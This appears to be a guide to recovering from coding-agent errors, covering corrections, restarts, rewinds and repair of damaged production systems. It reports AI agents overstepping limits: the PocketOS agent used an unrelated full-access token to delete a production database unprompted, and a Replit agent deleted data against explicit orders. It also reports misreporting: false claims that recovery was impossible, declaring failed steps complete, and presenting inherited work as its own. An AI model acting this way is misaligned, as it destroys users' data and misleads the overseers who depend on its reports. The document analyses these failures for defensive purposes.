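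> Your search at step 3 covered only the documentation folder, so it can't show that nothing else uses the price function. Search again from the project's top folder before you edit anything else. If other code does use it, restore the function and its tests from Git, and list any later changes that relied on the claim that the function was unused.

This message identifies the false claim and explains why the evidence for it was weak. The agent can check the correction itself, because the new search will find the checkout code. The message also covers the rewritten tests, which would otherwise keep passing.

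Agents don't always carry out the corrections they receive. In 39.4% of the failures that Wang and colleagues analysed for Cadence, the agent had good advice but followed only part of it, and in 2.8% it ignored the advice completely. That 2.8% is far below the 37% in Meta's sample, though the two studies counted different things. In one LivePlan run, the advisor correctly identified all five parts of a fix, but the agent later decided that one was a mistake, reversed it at step 56 and submitted an incomplete repair.

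One way to discourage partial compliance is to ask the agent to reply to each point. *AdaPRA* (2026), a system for data-science agents, lists each issue with its evidence and a suggested action. In its next step, the agent must either take the action or give a one-line reason why it does not apply yet. Wang and colleagues propose, but have not tested, a stricter version in which the monitor keeps a checklist and blocks submission until the agent has dealt with every item.

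The person supervising the agent can check whether it followed the correction. In the shop run, the developer would look for the new search in the record, see whether it started from the top folder, and run the original tests. In a long run, repeating the correction after the harness compacts the context can also help, because the summary may have dropped it. If the agent has read a specific, checkable correction and still works from the old claim, repeating the correction is unlikely to help.

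## Rewinding the run or starting again

An agent that keeps relying on a claim after being corrected may do better with that claim removed from its context. Anthropic advises Claude Code users to stop after two failed corrections on the same issue, clear the session, and write a more specific prompt that includes what they have learned. It says a clean session with a better prompt "almost always outperforms" a long one full of corrections. Anthropic's *Claude Code power user tips* describes a similar habit on the Claude Code team, whose members go back to planning as soon as a run goes wrong.

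OpenAI, by contrast, says in its guide to Codex that staying in the same thread is often better while the work is still part of the same problem, because the thread preserves the reasoning so far.

Neither company gives measurements to support its advice, but recent experiments offer some. Whether restarting helps depends largely on timing. Restarting early in a run with the same prompt usually wastes budget, but a restart can help after a clear failure if the agent has new information or reusable work.

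### What each option keeps and discards

Claude Code and VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, offer several options between correcting the agent and starting a new run. The table draws on Anthropic's *Using Claude Code* and VS Code's *Get an agent back on track*.

| Option | What it keeps | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Edit an earlier request and resend it (VS Code) | Everything before that request | The later conversation and the file changes since that request |
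| Rewind to a checkpoint | Everything before the chosen point | The later conversation, the later file edits, or both |
| Fork | The original conversation, plus a copy that can go a different way | Nothing |
| Compact | All files and a summary of the conversation | Details missing from the summary |
| Fresh session | All files and standing instructions | The whole conversation |

In the shop run, a fresh session would clear the false claim from the context but leave the rewritten function and tests in place. In Recovery-Bench, damaged files alone lowered performance. What researchers call a cold restart also returns the files to their original state, so a developer who wants one has to clear the session and restore the project from Git.

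Rewinding is also coarse. Claude Code creates a checkpoint at each user prompt, according to Anthropic, so a forty-step run that began with one prompt has a single checkpoint, at its start. Rewinding the shop run would therefore discard the agent's useful reading along with its bad search. In Anthropic's example of a good rewind, Claude reads five files and then tries an approach that fails. The user goes back to just after the file reads and tells Claude which approach to avoid and why. This works only if the user asked for the reading and the attempt in separate prompts, which is a good reason to request an investigation first and the changes afterwards.

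*Error Recovery and Rollback Patterns for Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that, as of April 2026, the command-line version of Codex had no production-ready undo. OpenAI had removed an experimental undo feature after it caused more problems than it solved, so users relied on Git to restore files.

VS Code warns that if two forked conversations share a folder, edits from one attempt appear in the other. Giving each conversation its own Git worktree, a separate working copy of the project, avoids this.

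### When a restart pays

Suppose an agent has a budget of B tokens and has spent b of them. Restarting improves its chance of completing the task only if

r(B − b) > c(B − b)

where r is the chance that a fresh run succeeds with the remaining tokens and c is the chance that the current run does. The fresh run has to repeat the early reading and searching, while the current run already has the results.

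In an invented example, an agent has a budget of 75,000 tokens and has used 20,000. Of 100 earlier attempts at similar tasks, 50 succeeded within 75,000 tokens, 35 within 55,000 and none within 20,000. With no other information, the current run has a 50% chance of success, compared with 35% for a fresh run, which would have only 55,000 tokens left. Restarting every run at this point would mean 15 fewer successes per 100 runs.

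A warning sign can make restarting the better choice. Suppose a sign appears in 60% of the runs that go on to fail and 20% of those that succeed. Among the 100 attempts, it would appear in 30 failures and 10 successes, so a run that shows it has a 25% chance of success, and restarting is better. If the sign appeared in 40% of failures and 30% of successes, a run that showed it would still have a 43% chance of success, and continuing would be better. With these figures, restarting is better only when the sign is at least about 1.9 times as common in failures as in successes.

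The sign also has to indicate a problem with the attempt, not just a hard task. If it appears mostly on hard tasks, a fresh run is less likely to succeed too, and the comparison between the current run and a fresh one may not change at all.

A restart can also be worthwhile without any warning sign if something raises the fresh run's chance of success. If a better prompt or some reusable work lifted that chance from 35% to 55%, restarting would beat continuing. Anthropic's advice to rewrite the prompt as well as clear the session relies on this.

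### Why restarts speed up some algorithms

The theory of restarts comes from randomised algorithms. *Optimal Speedup of Las Vegas Algorithms* (Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman, 1993) studies programs that make random choices and always return a correct answer, but take an unpredictable amount of time. Suppose such a program finishes in one second in half its runs and in 1,000 seconds in the rest. If it is left to finish, it takes about 500 seconds on average. If the user restarts it whenever it hasn't finished after one second, it takes two tries, or two seconds, on average.

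Restarts work here because the running times have a heavy tail, meaning that very long runs are common enough to dominate the average. The longer such a program has been running, the longer it probably still needs. By contrast, a program that always takes ten minutes gains nothing from a restart at minute five.

If the user knows how the running times are distributed, the best policy is to restart after a fixed interval. Luby and colleagues showed that without this knowledge, a schedule of time limits running 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2 and so on comes within a logarithmic factor of the best policy.

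Coding agents differ from these randomised algorithms in two ways. Restarting relies on some runs happening to finish quickly, and such runs are rare in coding. In the data that Srinivasan and colleagues analysed, at least 91% of runs needed more than 30,000 tokens. The algorithms also stop only when they have a correct answer, whereas a coding agent can stop with a wrong one.

### Restarting early with the same prompt

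Srinivasan and colleagues tested early restarts on 147,002 recorded runs from two public collections. The runs came from four combinations of an open-weight model and a harness, and many were repeated attempts at the same tasks.

They first tried to detect when an attempt was going badly. One monitor counted actions such as files opened, commands repeated and tests run. Another was trained only to compare attempts at the same task, and a third was a small language model that read the task and the recent steps. At 20,000 tokens, all of them scored close to 0.50 within tasks, no better than guessing, and easy tasks were no exception. On the largest collection, the action counts reached 0.56 by 60,000 tokens, but only 23% of the runs were still going by then.

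The researchers then replayed the records to see what restarting would have done. They stopped a run at 20,000 tokens and replaced it with another recorded attempt at the same task, chosen at random. The replacement had to succeed within the remaining budget. Under a 75,000-token limit, for example, it had 55,000 tokens.

The table shows success rates under that limit. One policy restarted the half of the active runs that a monitor rated worst, and the other restarted the same number of runs, chosen at random.

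| Model and harness | Continue | Restart runs rated worst | Restart at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, OpenHands | 46.2% | 41.5% | 42.0% |
| Qwen3.5, SWE-agent | 28.7% | 20.7% | 18.7% |
| Qwen3.5, OpenHands | 27.2% | 20.2% | 19.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5, OpenHands | 41.1% | 35.8% | 36.4% |

Continuing did better than restarting in all four cases, by five to eight percentage points. It also used fewer tokens. With Qwen3.5 in SWE-agent, continuing averaged 68,100 tokens, while restarting the runs rated worst averaged 69,900.

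The monitor beat random choice in two of the four cases. Srinivasan and colleagues found that almost all of the difference came from which tasks the monitor picked, so it is little evidence that the monitor recognised bad attempts. The monitor stopped more runs on hard tasks, where there were fewer successes to lose. Its choices between attempts at the same task changed the success rate by between −0.11 and +0.24 points.

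They repeated the comparison for each of the four combinations, using four token limits, seven alarm thresholds and both ways of choosing runs, for a total of 224 configurations. Continuing beat restarting in 216 of them, meaning it did at least as well on both success rate and token use and better on at least one. Seven others were exact ties. In the remaining one, restarting raised the success rate by 0.003 percentage points but used 376 more tokens per run.

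This is strong evidence against restarting a run early because it looks unpromising, but it covers a narrow case. All the models were open-weight, and the tasks were mostly in Python. Every stop came at 20,000 tokens, when only a third of the runs in the largest collection had edited any code, so restarting usually discarded an investigation when there was little damage to undo. The new run also started from the same prompt, with none of the old run's work. Anthropic's advice applies later, after corrections have failed and the user knows more than at the start.

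### Giving the new run the old edits

The restart system in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* carries some work from the old run into the new one. Its monitor, a small language model, reads the task and the last eight steps and may raise an alarm after step 20. The harness then starts a new run of the same model with an empty context and a fresh budget. It also saves the old run's changes to existing files as a patch, a list of edits that Git can apply or remove.

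The new agent can inspect the patch, apply it or remove it. The patch isn't applied at the start, and the prompt describes it as an unverified lead from a stopped attempt. The system doesn't pass on a written summary, because its developers found that long summaries drew the new agent back into the old reasoning.

On SWE-bench Verified, the agent, Qwen3.6-27B, solved 66.6% of tasks without restarts. A cold restart after each alarm gave 66.8%, and a restart with the old edits on offer gave 71.8%. The published rates make it possible to work out where the gain came from. For 1,000 runs, with the monitor set to stop about a quarter of the good ones, they give these approximate counts:

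| | Old edits offered | Cold restart |
|---|---|---|
| Failing runs stopped | 228 | 228 |
| Stopped failures that now succeed | 66 | 46 |
| Good runs stopped by mistake | 160 | 160 |
| Stopped good runs that now fail | 14 | 44 |
| Net change in successes | +52 | +2 |
| Extra tokens | 43.8% | 18.2% |

Thirty of the 50 additional successes came from good runs that the monitor stopped by mistake. A cold restart discarded their work, and more than a quarter of them then failed. With the old edits available, most of them succeeded again. The old edits also helped rescue 20 more of the failing runs, but their main effect was to reduce the number of successes lost to false alarms.

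The cold restart's near tie fits the restart rule. Since the retry got a fresh budget, it had about the same chance of success as any other attempt. Under Srinivasan and colleagues' shared limit, the retry had fewer tokens left and did worse. The gain from the old edits took 43.8% more tokens overall, some of which went to letting the old run finish its current changes after the alarm. When the harness cut the run off immediately, the share of good runs lost rose from 8.8% to 18.8%, probably because the new agent inherited half-finished edits.

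The gains were smaller for two other models. Qwen3.5-9B rose from 48.2% to 52.2%, and Gemma 4 31B rose from 62.2% to 65.2%. Their best cold restarts reached 50.8% and 64.0%, respectively. All these results come from one benchmark and one harness.

How the new agent receives the edits seems to matter. *SWE-Residual* (2026) tested agents that started with a previous agent's changes already in the workspace. They could have reverted to the original code, but none did. In one run, Gemini 3.8 Flash inspected the inherited work, ran the package's tests, which all passed, and submitted after 43 steps without changing any files. Its final message described the work as its own. The submission failed 11 hidden tests, all of which the same model passed from a clean start. The correct solution changed a file that neither the earlier agent nor Gemini had edited.

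The two studies differ in more than presentation, so they don't prove that switching the edits off by default is what helped. It is still an easy precaution. A new agent that begins with the original files uses the old work only if it decides to, rather than keeping it unless it notices a reason not to.

### After the run has clearly failed

The evidence for going back is stronger when a reliable check has already rejected the work. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, built a harness that saves the context and project files together before each model decision. When the agent judges that it is stuck, it picks an earlier point from a list and writes a note about what it has learned, such as an idea it has disproved. The harness restores the context and files to that point and adds the note.

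One study tested rewinding on 82 long engineering tasks, each with a hidden checklist. After every submission, the agent learned which item had failed first, and it could try again until it had failed the same item five times in a row. With GPT-5.4, the agent succeeded on 62.2% of the tasks when it continued from where it was, on more when it restarted from the original files with notes from earlier attempts, and on the most when it could rewind. The order was the same with the smaller GPT-5.4 mini. Agents that continued stopped improving earliest, which fits the idea that repeatedly repairing a bad state helps little.

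These conditions favour going back. The agent knew it had failed, it carried its notes across, and the researchers set no limit on tokens. None of this was true in Srinivasan and colleagues' replay. So the result supports the practitioners' advice for a run that has failed a trustworthy check, but it does not weaken the case for leaving an ordinary run alone at 20,000 tokens.

Anthropic's rule changes both the context and the prompt, and the prompt may matter more. In the PAUSE experiments, resumed and fresh runs with the same repair plan recovered almost the same number of tasks, though the resumed runs carried over no failed repairs.

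Other evidence suggests that a long history can narrow an agent's work. In one task in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol had to build a program that matched an existing one, delta. After 8.2 hours, its context listed one open item, the colouring of code. Over the next hour, 52 of the agent's 55 comparisons with delta concerned that item, and its program still passed 776 of the 949 hidden tests. Only one of the 173 failing tests concerned colouring by language. Two fresh sessions that started from the same code checked many features and passed more of the hidden tests within half an hour.

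That was a single run, and on two other tasks the continued session kept improving. Still, clearing the context and keeping the files was the right choice in that run, because the code was sound and only the agent's idea of what to do next was wrong. If instead the agent has understood its mistake but left the files in a mess, the user can restore the files, keep the conversation, and tell the agent what has changed. When both the context and the files are bad, as in the shop run, the user should go back to a point before the mistake or start over with clean files.

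### What to carry across

Jarmak recommends a restart when corrections no longer change how the agent understands the task. Signs include the agent proposing a design the user has already rejected, editing files it chose under an abandoned plan, or explaining a new failure with an old assumption. The length of the run is a poor guide, since one serious misunderstanding can make even a short run incoherent, while a long run can stay on course.

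Jarmak's restart package has three parts. A consolidated specification lists the current requirements and any open questions. A handoff records the state of the project, the changes made, the current failures and the checks already run. A starting instruction tells the new agent which of these documents to trust and what to do next. Jarmak keeps the requirements separate from the record of events so that an agent doesn't mistake something that happened for something the user wants. The argument rests partly on Laban and colleagues' chat experiments, and nobody appears to have tested the package as a whole.

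The specification should include the correction. For the shop, the original request was only to print the discount on the receipt. The new one should add that the amount charged at checkout must not change, since the first agent changed it.

Facts in an agent's notes should come with the command that established them. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) left agents on a simulated island for 30 hours, clearing their context every hour but letting them keep files of notes. One agent had recorded as a fact that it could not place a certain rock. Hours later it tried from a greater height and succeeded. In later tests, deleting a note about a useful technique made agents worse at the task that needed it, and deleting a false belief made them better. Notes can therefore carry mistakes as well as knowledge across a restart. Duke University's *Managing Context in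 Coding Agent Conversations* advises against saving long terminal transcripts and unverified claims copied from an agent.

Restoring the files can also make a true statement false. "All tests pass" may have been correct for the old agent's version of the code, so the developer should rerun the tests after the restore and record the new result.

The developer should save the old edits as a patch outside the restored project. `git diff` leaves out new files that Git isn't tracking yet, so the developer has to copy those separately. Restoring files doesn't stop programs the old agent started, and a server still running the old code could distort the new agent's test results.

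For the shop, the package might read:

> Print each customer's discount on the receipt. The amount charged at checkout must not change. A search today from the project's top folder showed that the checkout code uses the price function (output attached), and the original tests pass on the restored files. The file old-run.patch contains an unchecked receipt layout from a stopped run that wrongly changed the price function and its tests, so read the patch before you use any of it. Start by writing a test that buys a $100 coat at 10% off and expects a $90 charge and a receipt that shows a $10 discount.

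The receipt layout could save the new agent a dozen steps, but it can't be reused unchanged because it relies on the price function returning the discount. An agent that applied the whole patch would bring back the original bug. The test in the last line would catch that.

If a restart does no better, the developer can return to the old session. Claude Code, for example, lets users resume a conversation they have cleared. More restarts seldom help, though. In Srinivasan and colleagues' data, attempts at the same task mostly ended the same way, with a correlation of at least 0.71, where 1 means that every attempt at a task had the same outcome. If a fresh run with a good package fails in the same way as the old one, the task probably needs better information, a stronger model or a person.

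## Undoing what the agent did to live systems

Restoring a project's files and clearing the agent's context don't undo the agent's changes to other systems. A Git snapshot or a harness checkpoint holds copies of files in a folder. A production database keeps its own records, usually on another company's computers, so rows the agent deleted are still missing after the folder is restored. A payment remains in the records of the payment company and the customer's bank, and a sent message remains in the recipient's inbox.

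Rewinding the conversation can even add to the damage. If an agent charges a customer and the developer then rewinds to a point before the charge, the context no longer mentions it, so the agent may well charge the customer again.

### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of faults in business software, sorts the effects of an agent's actions into three kinds. After a reversible action, someone can return the system to its earlier state, for example by switching a website back to its previous version. A compensable action leaves a trace, but a second action can make up for it. A shop that charges a customer twice can refund one charge, though both will still appear on the statement. An irreversible action can't be undone or made up for. Vanlightly's *Remediation* gives the example of an email that the wrong person has already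 read.

An action's category can depend on timing and preparation. The shop's faulty price function was reversible until it went into service. After the first customer paid $10 for a coat that should have cost $90 with the discount, the shop could at best ask for the missing $80.

Deletions on Railway, a cloud hosting company, show how much preparation matters. In early April 2026, customers who deleted a volume (a virtual disk) from Railway's website could undo the deletion within 48 hours. Deletions through Railway's API, the interface that programs use to send requests, took effect at once. On 13 April, a customer, antjanlaban (2026), asked for help in *Postgress volume lost* after using the API to delete the wrong one of two volumes. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. Eleven days later, a coding agent also sent the API a request to delete a volume.

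### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. An AI agent deleted its production database on 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The two fullest accounts come from interested parties, but they agree on the main events. PocketOS's founder, Crane, wrote *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* before the data was restored. Abdelwahab wrote *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* for Railway afterwards.

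The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine job in the staging environment, a separate setup for testing, it found that some login details didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, which nobody had asked it to do. It searched for an API token, a string that works as a program's password, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to everything in the account. The agent sent one request, and nine seconds later the production data was gone. Railway stored the volume's backups with it, so they were lost too.

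Crane says Railway offered no way to restrict a token. Abdelwahab says Railway did offer tokens limited to a single workspace or project, but admits that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice clear. A project token might not have prevented the deletion, because the ordinary tokens on Abdelwahab's list differ in how much of an account they cover, and a token for managing the live site's domains would need to cover the production project. PocketOS needed a token that could change domains but not delete volumes.

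Accounts of the damage differ because they describe different points in the recovery. When Crane published his post on 25 April, more than 30 hours after the deletion, PocketOS was running on a three-month-old backup, without any newer data. About two days after the deletion, he announced that Railway had recovered the data, "apparently in full" according to *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Abdelwahab also says the customer has all its data back, and *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, ABC News, 2026) reports that both companies confirmed the recovery. Crane had already contacted lawyers and had reason to object if data was still missing, so the recovery was probably complete or close to it.

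According to Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, restoring the data took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in contact. If so, most of the two days was spent finding out that a usable copy existed. Crane didn't know that Railway kept "disaster backups" at another site, and the deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable on Railway's website.

The delay disrupted customers' businesses. On the Saturday, renters arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from calendars, confirmation emails and the records of Stripe, a payment company. Some newer customers no longer had an account in the restored database, but Stripe was still billing them. The missing records were recovered only after this disruption.

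The agent's single mistaken deletion became a two-day crisis because the API had no undo, the same request also deleted the ordinary backups, and nobody at PocketOS knew about the offsite copy.

### Failed recoveries in other incidents

In July 2025, an agent from Replit, a service for building apps by chatting with an AI, deleted a production database belonging to SaaStr, Jason Lemkin's community for software businesses. SaaStr says the database held 1,206 executive records and about as many company profiles. Lemkin had told the agent eleven times, in capital letters, not to change anything. He hadn't realised that the app used the same database for testing and live data.

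The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. Both claims were false. According to Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, a rollback also covers database changes. Vanlightly says Lemkin used the rollback to get the data back, while Fortune (2025) says he recovered it manually. The agent had little basis for its answer because, according to SaaStr, it had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he would have permanently lost data that was recoverable.

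A few days later, Google's command-line agent, Gemini CLI, lost a user's files after he asked it to move them into a new folder. Vanlightly's account and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* together describe what happened. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent continued as if it had worked. It then moved each file to the path where the folder should have been, overwriting the previous file each time, so only the last one survived. The agent listed the old folder, found it empty and declared the step complete.

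The source folder would be empty whether the move had succeeded or the files were gone. Listing the new folder would have shown which had happened. When the user asked the agent to reverse the move, it looked for the files in a folder that had never existed. The repair failed because the agent still believed the false claim that had caused the loss. A similar mistake occurred in the website run, but the files survived.

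In another case, Fortune (2026) reports that the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to update a website when the agent erased the live site and a database with years of course data. A setup mistake on a new laptop had caused the automation to misidentify which parts were real and which were safe to delete. Grigorev recovered the data with help from the support team at Amazon's cloud service, AWS, so the fix came from the provider and not the agent, as it had at PocketOS.

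An agent can also report damage that never happened. In May 2026, a Railway customer posted that Railway's own assistant had erased a volume and told him to look for a backup (danniel-porto, 2026, *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!*). Railway's automated reply pointed out that his screenshots marked both the removal and the replacement as "Discarded", so neither had taken effect. The assistant's changes wait for a person to apply them, and nobody had applied these.

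### How much a confession proves

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it wrote a long admission, including the line that gave Live Science its headline. Some of the admission repeats facts that anyone can check without relying on it: the agent sent the request, nobody had asked it to do so, and its instructions forbade destructive commands.

The agent also said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment. This part of its account explains the cause and is the hardest to verify. A model writes such an explanation from the record in its context and from the question, and an accusing question makes an apology more likely. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises caution about the details for this reason. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* supports that advice by showing mismatches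 between models' explanations and their behaviour.

An incorrect explanation can lead to the wrong fix. The admission suggests that staging and production may have shared a volume, in which case PocketOS should separate them. But if the agent instead picked up the production volume's identifier by mistake, separating the two environments would change little. Better evidence would include the files the agent read before the request, any reasoning the harness saved at the time, and Railway's record of which services used the volume.

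An agent's opinion on whether data is recoverable deserves the same doubt. The Replit agent correctly admitted the deletion but, in the same exchange, wrongly said a rollback was impossible. Goedecke, in *Do not yell at the language model*, argues against making a model admit its mistakes at all. Lemkin had the Replit agent write an apology to the company's support team. Text like this also stays in the context while the agent is supposed to be helping with the repair.

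### The order of repair

Whoever is responsible for the system should stop the agent, revoke its access, find out what actually happened, restore what was lost, and then reconcile the restored data with everything that has happened since. Nobody appears to have tested this sequence in an experiment, but each step addresses a problem from the incidents above.

Programs the agent started may keep running after its window is closed, and it may have scheduled jobs for later, so stopping the agent includes stopping those too. Abdelwahab writes that an agent that makes a mistake tends to keep going, sometimes making things worse. Railway has an interest in blaming the agent, but the Gemini case fits Abdelwahab's description.

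Revoking access should cover every credential the agent could have found, because the PocketOS agent used a token unrelated to its task. The person doing the repair needs a separate login that the agent has never been able to reach. Revoking a token doesn't necessarily cancel requests the provider has already accepted, so pending deletions need checking too.

Users should check the system's actual state through the provider's logs and direct queries, because agents in these cases both reported losses that hadn't happened and missed real ones. It helps to copy the damaged system before restarting or changing it. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, the Railway customer docrocket-mad lost a business's bookings and financial records to a command that erases a whole section of a database. The customer had copied the files before any restart, and so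 could try to reconstruct the records from the database's log of recent changes. Users should also tell the provider about the problem immediately, because undo periods run out, and ask specifically about offsite copies.

Sometimes an agent can't tell whether its action went through. Sah and colleagues describe an agent that asks a payment company to charge $1,200 for a subscription. The company makes the charge, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. To the agent, this looks the same as a request that never got through, and if it tries again, the customer pays twice.

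They tested such faults on 12 simulated business workflows. Each task ran twice under the same conditions, once normally and once with a single fault, and a recovery counted only if the normal run had succeeded. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 succeeded in 79% of normal runs. When the confirmation went missing and the system simply retried, the agent recovered in only 21% of the tasks it could otherwise do, and 58% of all trials produced a duplicate effect.

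On four of the workflows, the researchers also moved the fault to different moments. The table shows how often the agents recovered.

| Response to the fault | Before the change began | Partway through the change | After the change, confirmation lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Check the system, then retry | 77% | 26% | 75% |

Retrying is harmless if nothing has changed yet. If the change went through but was never confirmed, the agent can check for it and avoid repeating it. A half-finished change is much harder to recover from. Checking worked on one of the four workflows, where the agent saw that a new service was already running and moved on to the next step. On another, a leftover lock file blocked Git, and the agent had no permitted way to remove it. The checking method was a late addition to the study, and four simulated workflows are a small sample. The figures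 also reflect the retry rules at least as much as the models' judgement.

It is safest to restore data into a separate system instead of overwriting the damaged one. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, a guide to its hosted databases, describes a feature that creates a second database with the data as it stood at a chosen moment and leaves the original running. The operator can compare the two, then switch to the new one or copy back only the missing rows. Railway's documentation is inconsistent about what happens to newer backups when an operator restores an ordinary backup. The guide says they are removed, while Railway's *Backups* says they stay on the old volume. An operator without time to check which is right should copy the newer backups elsewhere before restoring.

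Reconciliation is often the longest step. Suppose the shop's last backup dates from 2 a.m. and an agent destroys the database at 11 a.m. The restored database is missing those nine hours of data, but the payment company still has records of the payments made in that time.

| What the records show | What probably happened | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| A payment with no matching order | The customer ordered after 2 a.m. | Recreate the order without charging again |
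| A payment for an order marked unpaid | The customer paid after 2 a.m. | Mark the order as paid |
| A refund for an order marked active | The customer cancelled after 2 a.m. | Cancel the order before it ships |
| An emailed order confirmation but no order or payment | The customer chose to pay on delivery | Recreate the order from the email |

The shop should pause automatic jobs until this is finished. Otherwise those jobs could use the restored database to send reminders to people who have already paid or ship coats that customers have cancelled. PocketOS probably had to reconcile twice, since its customers worked from the three-month-old backup until the newer data came back.

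### Whether the same agent should do the repair

The agent that caused the damage has the record of what it did and is already connected to the system. But it may still hold the belief behind the damage, as the Gemini agent did. Vanlightly argues that such an agent shouldn't attempt the repair, because the confusion that led to the first mistake also affects the fix.

*Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang et al., 2026) introduces the most relevant benchmark, BackBench, a set of 50 repair tasks on a virtual Linux desktop. In one, an agent has posted a spreadsheet of sensitive employee data in a public channel of a mock workplace chat. The repair involves deleting the message, checking who still has access, sharing the file in the right channel and telling the people affected. Deleting the message doesn't undo the exposure to anyone who has already read it, so even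 a good repair only limits the harm.

Li and colleagues compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 working alone with two systems in which it drafted ten repair plans and a second model chose one. People then watched pairs of repairs and picked the better one. They preferred the two-model system to Sonnet alone about 67% of the time when the second model had learned from human preferences, and 61% of the time when it followed written criteria. These comparisons don't show how many desktops ended up safe.

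In every BackBench task, the researchers created the damage before the agent started. BackBench therefore tests how well an agent repairs damage it didn't cause, and it has no comparison with an agent that has its own mistake in its context. It also assumes that someone has already noticed the harm, whereas the Gemini agent didn't notice until the user objected.

Evidence from coding runs is mixed on whether a failed agent's history hurts recovery. In Recovery-Bench, a new agent did worse when it received the failed agent's full list of actions. In the PAUSE experiments, an old context did little harm once the agent had a good plan, but those agents had not yet edited any source code. A cautious approach is to have a person or a fresh agent investigate with read-only access, using the old record as a list of commands to verify. This keeps the original agent out of the repair while still making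 use of what it knew about its actions.

A fresh agent may still repeat the old one's reasoning if it runs on the same model. In *Lost in Recovery* (2026), a study of agents that operate a desktop, a separate agent does the repair. It has its own instructions and a limit of ten steps per attempt, but it runs on the same model. The researchers had to add randomness to one of the study's models to keep it from repeating the same action after returning to an earlier state.

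An agent can draft the options for a repair, but the owner should make some of the choices, because people disagree about them. Li and colleagues collected 1,130 comparisons of written repair plans and found that people generally preferred quick, narrowly targeted plans to thorough ones. But when two people rated the same pair, their agreement was only slightly better than chance (a kappa of 0.15). Reasonable people will also disagree about whether the shop should ask its customers for the missing $80.

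### Safeguards that work without the agent's cooperation

PocketOS and Lemkin had both explicitly told their agents not to do what the agents then did. A written rule works only if the model follows it, so protections in systems the agent can't change are more reliable. The table matches four of these protections with the incidents.

| Safeguard | Where it would have helped | What it leaves exposed |
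|---|---|---|
| Credentials limited to the task | PocketOS | Damage within the permitted task |
| Separate databases for testing and live use | Replit | Live systems that the agent can reach by another route, as at PocketOS |
| Delayed deletion | PocketOS and the 13 April case | Data erased by a command inside the database |
| Backups beyond the agent's reach | All of the data losses | Payments, messages and anything newer than the last backup |

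A credential should allow only the necessary operations, in the necessary environment, for as short a time as possible. It should not be in any file the agent can read. Railway now offers a connection for AI tools that uses short-lived tokens and a fixed set of operations, and lets the customer choose which projects it covers. This connection adds little protection if an old token with full access is still on the same computer.

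Since the PocketOS incident, Railway has applied the 48-hour delay to deletions through its API. The delay protects volumes but not the data inside them. In docrocket-mad's case, a command had erased the data but left the volume intact. A reply on Railway's forum, marked as the solution, said the company couldn't help without backups that the customer had set up. The customer complained that Railway's post about PocketOS had implied wider protection.

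Replit now separates test databases from live ones. Its workspace checkpoints can roll back a test database, while a live one has separate backups. To restore from one of those backups, the user must type the word "restore". Replit says the data this replaces isn't deleted, but users need help from its support staff to get it back.

A backup counts as separate only if the credential that deletes the data can't also delete the copy. Railway's *Backups* page still warned in December 2026 that wiping a volume deletes all of its backups. Its database guide recommends a daily export to offsite storage, but the sample instructions create that storage inside the same project. A user notes in the forum thread *What are best practices for backing up the production data?* that deleting the project would delete the storage too. Railway allows 48 hours to recover a deleted project. Storing the export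 with another provider, under a login that isn't on the agent's machine, protects it from that deletion.

Payments need a different kind of protection. An idempotency key is a label on a request that lets the receiving service recognise a repeat and ignore it. The agent's operator can attach a key, but it only works if the service honours it. In UndoBench, adding keys raised recovery after a lost confirmation only from 21% to 33%, because most of the services ignored them. When the researchers made every service honour the keys, agents recovered in 741 of 762 cases and caused no duplicates.

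Another approach is to require an undo before allowing a change. *EvoUndo* (2026), from the team behind UndoBench, applies this to agents that modify their own harness. Each change must come with a program that saves what the undo will need, a recovery program, and a list of everything the change affects. The system runs the change and compares the actual effects with the list, so an agent can't pass by leaving an effect off the list. The agent also can't alter the change while fixing the undo, so it can't pass by making the change do nothing. The idea is harder to apply to live systems. UndoBench tested a restricted version that couldn't inspect the remote service or reverse a change there, and in the main study it recovered 44% of the time, compared with 43% for simple retries.

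Restoring a saved copy also works better than reconstructing the original later. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) tested this on changes to an agent's instructions. Putting back the saved original restored the agent's earlier behaviour to within the test's margin of one task in 20. When a model had to write an undo without seeing the original, the earlier behaviour did not return, and the two methods differed by about three tasks in 20. The test used only three reconstructed undos, all worded much alike, and ran the two methods on different tasks.

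None of these copies is dependable until someone has restored from it. Railway's guide recommends regular drills in which the operator loads a backup into a scratch database, compares its row counts with those of the live system and spot-checks recent entries. It also suggests recording how long the restore took and how old the backup was. At PocketOS, a drill that assumed the loss of the whole volume would have shown that the newest backup the company could restore by itself was three months old.

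## Testing how well an agent recovers

Most benchmarks score an agent by its pass rate, the share of runs that end in success. A run counts the same whether the agent made no mistakes or made five and repaired them all. Suppose e is the share of runs with a serious mistake, one that will sink the run unless the agent repairs it, and r is the share of those runs that the agent rescues. Then

pass rate = (1 − e) + e × r

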